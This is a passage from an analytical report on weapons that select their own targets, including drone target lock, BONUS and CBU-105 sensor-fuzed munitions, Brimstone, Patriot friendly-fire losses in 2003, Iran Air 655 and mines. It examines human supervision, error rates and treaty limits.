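The tracker can also jump to another object. It follows whatever most resembles the last picture of the target, so if two similar trucks pass each other, or one drives behind smoke, the closest match in the next frame may be the wrong truck. Bondar's paper lists fast-moving and camouflaged targets among those that current systems have difficulty tracking. None of the hit rates above measures how often a lock jumps, and the ministry's scenario could not have tested this because it had only one vehicle. A jump within a column of tanks does the attacker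 little harm, but on a road that soldiers share with refugees, it could kill people whom the pilot had seen and chosen not to attack. The pilot can notice that the square has moved to another vehicle, and may be able to correct it, only while the video lasts.

### From following an object to searching for one

If the software loses the truck behind a row of trees, a designer can have the drone abandon the attack or look for the truck again. To look again, the software needs a description of the truck, which other trucks may also fit. If it accepts the first match, the drone is searching for anything that fits a target profile rather than the one object the pilot chose. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) quotes an expert who describes a further step, in which the operator guides a drone to the target's area and, if contact fails, the drone searches for and identifies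 the target by itself. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control.

A drone with target lock and one that chooses its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision, as the Hindustan Times points out. Makers are openly working on software that chooses targets. The Fourth Law plans five stages of autonomy, the third of which is "target detection and engagement", according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). Another firm, ZIR System, already offers a module that detects objects including infantry, tanks and civilian cars, and can lock on from a kilometre away. CSIS reports that the company wants a system that flies, detects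 and engages independently.

The change matters much more to the user than to the engineer. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Ukraine deliberately keeps people in charge of choosing targets for its long-range drones, because these drones spend hours over civilian areas. That is a sensible limit. A drone that spends three seconds looking for a lost truck in a field the pilot has just seen adds little uncertainty. Running the same software for an hour over a town would bring back all the problems of searching a large area for a long time.

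Some systems already fall between the two. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes an interceptor that Ukraine tested against Russian Shahed attack drones. An operator watches moving targets, selects one and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies there, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. A person picks the target, but the software has to find it again at close range. That would be a serious weakness over a ground battle. It matters less in the sky, because few other objects there resemble a Shahed, and hitting a different Shahed from the one selected would still stop an attack drone.

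Public descriptions often leave unclear whether a person or the software picks the target. РБК-Україна headlined its report on the September tests *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* ("The drone itself finds and destroys the target"). LB.ua (2026) wrote that each drone had to "independently acquire" the vehicle. The ministry said that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". These accounts are consistent with a pilot choosing the vehicle before the software locked on, but also with a soldier only deciding to launch a drone that then found the vehicle itself.

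Wreckage may not show whether a pilot marked the target, either. Investigators could establish what the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was looking for because the software on its computer was unencrypted. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and that would also make it hard for an outside investigator to tell whether a pilot was involved in choosing the target.

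## Sensor-fuzed munitions and the Brimstone missile: a short search in a small area

Engineers were designing artillery shells that could pick out a tank long before drones had software that could recognise a truck. Swedish work on one such shell, BONUS, began in 1982. BONUS is a sensor-fuzed munition, a type of weapon that searches for only a few seconds. The user chooses a patch of ground and fires, and sensors then determine which vehicle there the weapon strikes, much as in the invented attack on the tank behind the ridge. The British Brimstone missile can also search for vehicles, by radar, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) later asked for a laser mode that lets a person mark the exact target.

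### How one submunition finds a tank

An ordinary 155-millimetre gun can fire a BONUS shell up to 35 kilometres. The shell carries two submunitions, smaller weapons that separate from it in the air. According to Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services, the shell ejects two containers at a height of 800 to 2,200 metres above the target area. The containers slow down and release one submunition each. Small wings unfold and steady each submunition as it spins towards the ground.

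The search begins at a height of 175 metres, according to *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson, 2002), a presentation of the maker's data. The sensor looks down at an angle, so each spin traces a circle on the ground, and the first circle is 200 metres across. The submunition falls at 45 metres a second and spins 15 times a second, so with each turn it drops 3 metres and the circle's radius shrinks by about 1.7 metres. A tank is wider than that, so it cannot fit undetected between the turns of the spiral. The search takes just under four seconds and covers 32,000 square metres, or four to five football pitches. That is about an eighth of the 500-metre square in the invented attack.

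During those four seconds, the submunition compares what it senses with its target profile. The first version of BONUS measured only heat. The second, the Mk II, also measures an object's shape with a laser and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. When both readings match the profile, the warhead fires a metal slug down into the vehicle's roof, where the armour is thinnest.

The munition fires at the first match it finds, without searching the whole area for the best target. Because it searches in an inward spiral, it will tend to hit the tank furthest from the centre. The gun crew does not choose which tank it hits.

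If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself when its time runs out or it reaches the ground. Jenzen-Jones points out that the public still needs to know what these warheads do when they self-destruct, including whether they fire the slug and where it goes if the warhead is pointing the wrong way.

The German SMArt 155 shell works in a similar way, but its two submunitions descend by parachute, use radar as well as heat sensors, and cover 35,000 square metres each. The American CBU-97 is a bomb that releases forty small warheads called skeets. Each skeet searches its own patch and destroys itself after eight seconds if it has found nothing. Together, the forty skeets cover an area commonly given as about 460 by 150 metres. The CBU-105 is the same bomb with a guided tail that corrects for wind.

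Gerhardsson reports a test of 25 BONUS submunitions, each with a target inside its search area. Nineteen detected the target and 16 hit it. Three found nothing and destroyed themselves. The other three gave false alarms, presumably by firing at something else. If so, 3 of the 22 that fired, or 14 per cent, did so by mistake, though with so few firings the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. A false alarm would be at least as likely over an area with no tank, because the submunition could not detect a tank first and stop searching.

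Those submunitions had only heat sensors. The laser in the Mk II should prevent many of the same mistakes because it detects shape, and a warm patch of ground isn't shaped like a tank. The maker's data sheet, BAE Systems' *155mm BONUS* (2017), claims that the combined sensors separate "combat-worthy targets from false targets" but gives no error rate. Armies are still buying the shell. BAE Systems described a recent Swedish order as the country's third since 2017.

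### Iraq in 2003

American B-52 crews first used the CBU-105 in combat in early April 2003, when they dropped six on a column of Iraqi tanks. Burnham, in *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, an Air Force news report, dates the attack to 2 April and says it destroyed the tanks, which were heading south out of Baghdad. US Central Command, quoted in AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003), dated it to 1 April and said the aim was to stop the column from reaching coalition troops.

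The six bombs held 240 skeets, and no crew member assigned any of them to a particular tank. Doing so would probably have gained little, since the crews wanted to hit the whole column. The danger in such an attack is that a skeet will hit a vehicle on the same road that isn't part of the column.

An attack near Kirkuk later that month covered much more ground. Senior Master Sergeant John Knight, an American airman who directed air strikes from the ground, asked for 16 CBU-105s against armoured vehicles, guns, lorries and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. Each skeet searched a small patch for a few seconds, but the attack used 640 skeets and covered about 1.1 square kilometres if the bombs' areas did not overlap. Knight said afterwards that the bombs had destroyed more in five minutes than 16 ordinary ones could have. Jenzen-Jones takes the remark from a promotional video by Textron, the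 bomb's maker. Knight also credited the CBU-105 with a "zero dud rate", which Jenzen-Jones says the evidence from real use clearly contradicts.

Aircraft dropped 88 of these bombs during the war, according to Human Rights Watch. The US Army also fired SADARM, an American shell similar to SMArt, for the first time in combat. Two officers whose division used it reported that 108 shells destroyed 48 vehicles. Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War* gives 121 shells, but for a larger group of units. Each shell carried two submunitions, so by the officers' figures fewer than one submunition in four destroyed a vehicle. The rest may have found no target, missed, malfunctioned or hit a vehicle that another had already destroyed.

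These figures are counts of vehicles destroyed and munitions used. They don't show how many of the vehicles were civilian, or how many still had crews in them, so they are evidence that the weapons can hit vehicles but not that they hit the right ones.

### Why the cluster munitions treaty exempts some of them

Any weapon that scatters explosive submunitions is technically a cluster munition. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans most of them. The war in Iraq had recently shown the danger they pose to civilians. A standard American volley of six rockets released 3,864 small grenades over a circle two kilometres across. Most exploded on whatever lay beneath them, but about 16 per cent failed to explode, which would leave some 600 live grenades on the ground. In Nadir, a poor neighbourhood of al-Hilla, local elders told Human Rights Watch that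 a cluster attack on 31 March 2003 had killed 38 civilians.

Article 2(2)(c) of the treaty exempts a munition that avoids these two dangers, indiscriminate effects over an area and unexploded submunitions. To qualify, it must meet all five of these conditions:

- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is of a design that detects and engages "a single target object".
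- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not gone off.
- Each also has an electronic feature that makes it inert, for example because a battery runs down.

Under the treaty's third condition, a submunition must find its own target to escape the ban. Many campaigners in the debate about autonomous weapons now object to weapons that do this. In 2008, however, these submunitions were compared with grenades that have no sensors to find a target. A submunition that destroys itself when it finds no tank is a clear improvement on those grenades.

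Jenzen-Jones applied the treaty's test to five munitions. He judged that all five met the last three conditions, though he could not confirm the self-deactivating feature on the Russian bomb. Whether the treaty bans each munition therefore depended on the number and weight of its submunitions.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt from the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
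| SMArt 155 shell | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| SADARM shell | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |
| CBU-97 and CBU-105 bombs | 40 | 3.4 kg | No |
| Russian RBK-500 SPBE bomb | 15 | 17.3 kg | No |

Campaigners had objected to an exemption throughout the negotiations. At a conference in Wellington in February 2008, Human Rights Watch (2008) complained that nobody outside armies and manufacturers knew enough about these weapons to judge them. It said that armed forces had used only one type, in small numbers, with no public record of the results. It undercounted the types, since its own reports on Iraq had listed both the CBU-105 and SADARM, but it was right about the missing record. In Dublin, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008) accepted that weapons with sensors, self-destruction and very few submunitions might in theory avoid the usual harm. It wanted governments to prove this, because almost every earlier cluster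 munition had performed worse than its makers and users claimed.

Human Rights Watch also feared that if sensors alone were enough for an exemption, states could later build less accurate weapons with far more submunitions. The limits on number and weight partly prevent this. Jenzen-Jones cites critics who call both limits largely arbitrary, because neither does anything by itself to prevent indiscriminate effects or unexploded submunitions. His own examples support the critics. The treaty bans a particular Russian submunition in a bomb that holds fifteen but allows it in a rocket that holds five.

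The limit on number is less arbitrary than these critics suggest, since it caps how many wrong vehicles one munition can hit. But it applies to each munition, not to the whole attack. Gerhardsson estimated that gunners in a sandy desert would need 6 to 12 BONUS shells, carrying 12 to 24 submunitions, for an even chance of destroying 30 per cent of a group of armoured vehicles. The treaty allows an artillery unit to fire twenty of these shells, which release forty submunitions, as many as one CBU-105.

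The most serious objection is that the "point target" a sensor homes in on could easily be a civilian vehicle. Human Rights Watch reported this warning from Colin King, who had given a presentation on the technology in Wellington. The treaty's final text does not deal with the problem. A submunition that fired at any warm engine could meet all five conditions, because a family car is also a single object. Jenzen-Jones notes that older types still in service have only a limited ability to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The treaty also sets no limit on how large an area a submunition may search or for how long. BONUS searches for four seconds because its makers built it to fall quickly.

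### Brimstone's two modes

Brimstone's designers were preparing for a Cold War battle. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* describes it as a "fire and forget" missile for use against armoured formations. In radar mode, the aircrew sets a search area and launches the missile, which then searches that area for a radar return that matches an armoured vehicle. A crew could fire several missiles at a column of tanks and turn for home without selecting individual targets.

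Brimstone entered service in March 2005. In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent request for a laser seeker, according to CSIS, and the dual-mode version followed in 2008. Its laser mode works like the laser-guided missile in the hypothetical tank attacks. If a bus pulls up beside the target, the person aiming the laser can move the beam away while the missile still has time to turn.

CSIS mentions the RAF's request without explaining it, but the trade press gives reasons. FlightGlobal reported in 2011 that the radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement in the wars Britain was then fighting. Defense Media Network attributes the change to the war in Afghanistan, where "fire and forget" was no longer acceptable. Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* describes a need for a weapon with a "man-in-the-loop" that would cause little unintended damage and could hit stationary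 and fast-moving targets under restrictive rules.

These accounts agree, but they are secondhand, and the rules were probably not the only reason. The Taliban had no armoured formations, and a profile that fits tanks is of little use against fighters in a pickup. A profile loose enough to include the pickup would also include every farmer's truck. A person with a laser can choose one pickup among many for reasons that don't show up on radar, such as having just seen men fire from it.

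The dual-mode Brimstone has both laser and radar guidance. Crews can select the mode from the cockpit, so the missile can be an autonomous weapon on one flight and an ordinary guided missile on the next. The RAF used both modes in Libya in 2011. *RAF Tornados attack Libyan armoured vehicles*, a British government news story from March 2011, reports Brimstone strikes on vehicles that were threatening civilians in Ajdabiya. Until September, crews in Libya fired the missiles one at a time, using laser guidance.

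On 15 September, RAF crews fired about two dozen Brimstones in a radar-guided salvo near Sebha, the first time the missile had been used this way in combat. According to *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, the government's account, NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles, and the radar guided each missile to a separate target. People chose where and when to fire, and the missiles' radars determined which vehicles to hit. American policy would probably class even this as semi-autonomous if the crews' procedures made it likely that the missiles would hit only the group the crews had selected.

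Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, about one for every three missiles. The RAF thought it had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others. Defense Media Network gives a reported success rate of 98 per cent for more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya, but that rate isn't comparable with the proportion of vehicles seen burning, because a missile can hit a vehicle without setting it alight.

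The government's account omits the size of the area the missiles searched and the age of NATO's sighting, so an outsider cannot work out how much the crews knew. It does mention reports that troops in Sebha were shelling civilians, so there were civilians somewhere in the district, and their distance from the tanks would have mattered a great deal.

### What the user could know before firing

A commander who fires BONUS at a field can know a lot about what is there. Because the search lasts only four seconds, the age of that information matters far more than the length of the search. Suppose a drone has just shown tanks in the field and no civilians, and civilians arrive at the rate in the earlier example, one every two hours on average. The chance that anyone arrives during the search is about 1 in 1,800. If the shell takes 80 seconds to get there, the chance that someone has arrived by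 the end of the search is still about 1 per cent. But if the drone's picture was already twenty minutes old when the gun fired, the chance rises to 16 per cent.

Moving targets are harder. A column driving at 30 kilometres an hour crosses a 200-metre circle in 24 seconds and covers nearly 700 metres while the shell is in the air. The gunners have to aim where they expect the column to be. If it stops or turns off, the submunitions will search a stretch of road that nobody has checked, and may find another vehicle there.

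Nobody can stop the attack in those last four seconds. The ICRC suggested in 2016 that control over missiles of this kind may depend partly on whether people can still communicate with them, for example to deactivate them. With BONUS, a stop button would be almost useless, because a person would be unlikely to notice a problem and press it in time. However, the short search leaves little time for conditions in the area to change. This is a reasonable substitute for supervision when the user has just observed the area, but it would not work for a weapon that searches for hours.

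The earlier problem of the tank whose crew has climbed out remains even when the search is short. Heat and shape together can show that something the size of a tank has been running its engine, but not whether anyone is inside. A tank that its crew left ten minutes ago is the same size and nearly as warm as before, while a crewed tank whose engine has been off all night may be too cold to match. Brimstone's radar has the same limitation, since an empty tank reflects radar much as a crewed one does.

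This matters because armies use these weapons against stationary vehicles. In Iraq, American commanders asked for SADARM to destroy such vehicles, some of which could have been empty. An army is usually allowed to destroy an abandoned enemy tank to stop the enemy from recovering it, so hitting an empty one often just wastes a shell. Hitting a tank is much worse if its crew is standing beside it, trying to surrender. The submunition's sensors cannot tell these cases apart, but a drone that watched the tank for ten minutes before the attack could show the commander which one applied.

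## Patriot air defence in 2003: people supervising a machine that classifies targets

A Patriot battery shoots down missiles and aircraft. Unlike a BONUS submunition, which nobody can stop during its four-second search, it has operators who watch what its radar detects and can stop it from firing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men on board.

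### How a battery classifies a track

A typical battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers, with vehicles to power and support them, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. For each object it detects, the radar keeps a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The computer sorts tracks into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missile, cruise missile and anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, explains that the computer uses the object's flight path and other features, such as its point of origin, to classify it. The two operators in the control station see a symbol for the class on their screens, not a picture of the object.

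The battery also uses an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. It sends out a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The lack of a reply is poor evidence that an object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed will be as unresponsive as an enemy missile.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army, to describe the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

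The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misclassify something. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is all or nothing, since it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

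That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched the system to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came away confident in it, despite anecdotal reports that batteries had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the officers who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado on 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, at 2.48 am local time. As it began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's profile for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight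 at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, wrote that the operators were newly trained and destroyed the aircraft from 25 kilometres away.

The crew could have waited. The RAF board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, the crew might have been killed while waiting, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

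The crew could also have asked battalion headquarters about the aircraft, but only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The RAF board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The ministry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. It writes that the crew launched the missile but does not specify the mode.

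The battery also could not make a second IFF check. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, so it could query only the encrypted Mode 4. The RAF board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have made no difference, because the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, which could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

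The profile was probably the most important fault. Its designers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so it was very broad. The RAF board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A narrower profile might have missed an unfamiliar missile, but the broad one also matched a jet coming in to land at an airbase that coalition aircraft used every day.

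If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew selected the target, but they had little to go on except the computer's classification and the absence of an IFF reply, which the computer had already taken into account. Their approval therefore added hardly any new information.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

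In Hawley's account of how this arrangement failed, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level, who oversaw several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

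The man who ordered the launchers brought to ready did not realise that his order activated the system. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which investigated Patriot's performance in the war, reported instead that the system classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the missile's seeker selected the aircraft, and the computer never did. His account is more detailed, and he led the Army's efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the losses, but he published it fourteen years later.

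An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence against firing was obvious only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The pilot of an American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy air-defence system after its radar locked onto the aircraft.

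### About 4,000 friendly flights for each missile

In 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. As with the tanks and civilian vehicles earlier, even a low error rate can produce more false matches than real ones. If the computer had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false matches alongside the nine real missiles, and 82 per cent of its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. To produce only nine false matches, it would have had to mistake just one flight in about 4,500.

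Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. That rate is low because the batteries engaged only 11 targets altogether, and 18 per cent of those engagements killed friendly airmen.

The computer must have made more errors than there were shootdowns, because crews did not fire at every false missile. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who accompanied Patriot units and said the system showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Each aircraft could also fly past many Patriot fire units. The coalition had about 60, and if each had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for an error.

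Better IFF would have removed many of these chances, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also recommended safe corridors to keep returning friendly aircraft away from places where a battery might mistake them for missiles.

The ratio depends on the war, and the same error rate would do far less harm if an enemy fired hundreds of missiles while few friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited such heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq, where it wanted operators to have more control.

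### Trust, boredom and lost skill

Operators can catch a computer's mistakes only if they look for them. Automation bias grows when the machine is usually right, because a crew that has watched it work for months has little reason to expect an error and gradually stops making checks that seem pointless.

Boredom makes this worse. In an email quoted by Hawley, Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation" and their poor grasp of what their screens showed. He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate.

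Operators also lose skills that the machine no longer requires them to practise. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army reduced crews' training and experience after 1991, and that the remaining training relied on rote drills, which prepared crews badly for unfamiliar situations. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

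Automation bias alone does not explain either of the 2003 losses. The crew that shot down the Tornado queried its IFF, and according to the RAF board, the Army had trained them to trust the system and fire early. Trusting the system was official policy, and a more sceptical crew would have had few ways to test its doubts. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did not realise that his order would let the computer fire, which points to poor training and a confusing design more than to excessive trust.

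Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several incidents in which such systems shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. They argue that as software took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. In their view, the operators' role is now minimal but also impossibly complex, because they have little to do for hours and then have seconds to find a mistake in a process they may not understand. The change came through many small upgrades, so armed forces came to treat this reduced role as normal without openly debating it.

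This fits Patriot's history well. But Bode and Watts chose incidents that had ended in disaster, so their sample cannot show how often operators notice an error and hold fire. Some of the incidents are also weak evidence that automation was to blame. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran said the crew had taken it for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach their superiors, and an operator without any automation would have had the same difficulty.

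Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how a system chooses targets, know what is happening around it, and can scrutinise its choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a decision to make but lacked at least the last two. A rule requiring only human approval would have been met that night if the battery was in semi-automatic mode.

### Iran Air 655: a captain chooses the wrong target

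On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The ship's commander, Captain Rogers, decided to fire based on what his crew told him, and Aegis did not select the airliner.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The aircraft flew towards the ship, did not answer radio warnings and had left 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure. A crew member picked up an IFF signal of a type linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from another aircraft at the airfield, and announced that the contact was an F-14.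 One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the label.

Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he ordered the launch, a crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. It was actually climbing, and Aegis had recorded its altitude correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew had also misread the aircraft's speed and believed it was flying as fast as a fighter.

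The investigators could not fully explain the error. *The Fog of War*, an account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a likely cause. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474. It then changed this to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using for the same aircraft, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing at 360 knots.

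The computer had the right altitude, but its renumbering made it easy for people to attach the wrong altitude to the airliner. The crew could have checked the correct figure but did not. They were already expecting an attack, and a report of a descending aircraft fitted that expectation.

Carlson, the captain of the less advanced Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing and was not giving off the radar emissions of an F-14. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis was giving its crew a better picture than his own.

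Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive, since even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that range. He was defending an officer of his own service, but Rogers had other reasons to fear an attack. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet and decided not to fire on it. Two missiles from the jet killed 37 of his crew, and the Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first.

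Flight 655 shows that people can select the wrong target even with accurate sensor data and several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew had. An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. If someone had programmed it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and did not respond to warnings, it would also have shot down Flight 655.

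### When there is no time to choose

The case for automation is strongest against ballistic missiles. At an assumed speed of 1,500 metres a second, a missile covers 90 kilometres in a minute. Hawley writes that the steps of an interception are too complex and too fast for people to carry out directly. If many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving each shot may fall so far behind that some missiles get through. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that a human in the loop can make defence less effective on ships that defend themselves at superhuman speeds.

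Patriot's record against missiles in Iraq supports this view. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Approval often takes longer than a missile's flight. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

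The need for speed is a weaker justification for the loss of the Tornado, because an object that can be mistaken for a landing aircraft calls for more checking than a ballistic missile does. The crew had a minute, and a battery with better communications might have used it to check. Hawley's early studies for the Army had already suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats.

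The compromise of allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles would still leave aircraft at risk from false tracks. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles when a false missile appeared on the screen. A safer version would also require another sensor to confirm the track before a launcher could fire. In 2005 the Defense Science Board found that American air defences did not yet have the links or the software to compare tracks in this way.

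### Supervision since 2003

The Army later added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to query the computer's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in January 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

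Some of the causes arose before the system reached its crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Patriot losses and the Vincennes disaster to flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software. Hawley likewise complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements early and leaves most testing until the design is nearly complete. By the time operators discover that a display confuses them, it is often too late or too expensive to redesign it.

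American law may not have required a human decision before Patriot fires. Bode and Watts write that it has required an "affirmative human decision" for missile defences such as Patriot, but the provision that Hawley quotes covers only strategic defences against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, early in their flight. Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, so the provision probably does not apply to it. Hawley adds that officials also speak of "positive human control", a requirement that nobody has clearly defined, and that they may consider it met by "a warm body" at the control station.

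The ICRC reported in 2025 that people still watch most autonomous weapons while they operate, but these people may lack information and time, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. Patriot crews also have more kinds of object to tell apart now, because newer versions of the system can engage cruise missiles and loitering munitions as well as aircraft and ballistic missiles. CSIS lists 18 countries that operate Patriot.

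Slower targets give people more time to decide. A drone flying at an assumed 50 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in a minute, while the ballistic missile covers 90. The operator of the Ukrainian interceptor described earlier has time to pick out one Shahed before ordering an attack. An army could therefore require a person to approve each shot at a drone and keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles, unless so many drones arrive that the operators can't keep up.

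## Mines, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the Harpy: weapons that wait or search for hours or longer

A Patriot operator who spots a mistake in time can stop the battery from firing, but usually nobody watches a land mine after soldiers lay it, and it can stay dangerous for years. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s and the Israeli Harpy drone search for only minutes or hours, but they cover a far larger area than a mine, and their users cannot call them back. Mines, the Tomahawk and the Harpy all rely on simple sensors that detect little more than a weight, a radar echo or a radio signal.

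### Mines stay in one place for years

The soldier who lays a mine chooses the exact spot, and only someone or something at that spot can set it off, so a mine's search area is smaller than any missile's. But the soldier does not know who will come there, or when.

Over a long enough time, even a rare mistake becomes likely. If a civilian steps on a particular spot once every two years on average, the chance that a civilian sets off a mine there is about 4 per cent within 30 days and more than 99 per cent within ten years, provided nothing else sets it off first. By then the war may be over, and the soldiers who knew where the mines were may have gone home.

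The law deals with this partly by limiting how long a mine can work. Under the 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, armed forces must record where they lay mines and clear them after the fighting ends. They must also either keep anti-personnel mines inside a marked, fenced and guarded area or use mines that destroy themselves, with a backup that makes them inert if self-destruction fails. At least nine in ten of these self-destructing mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

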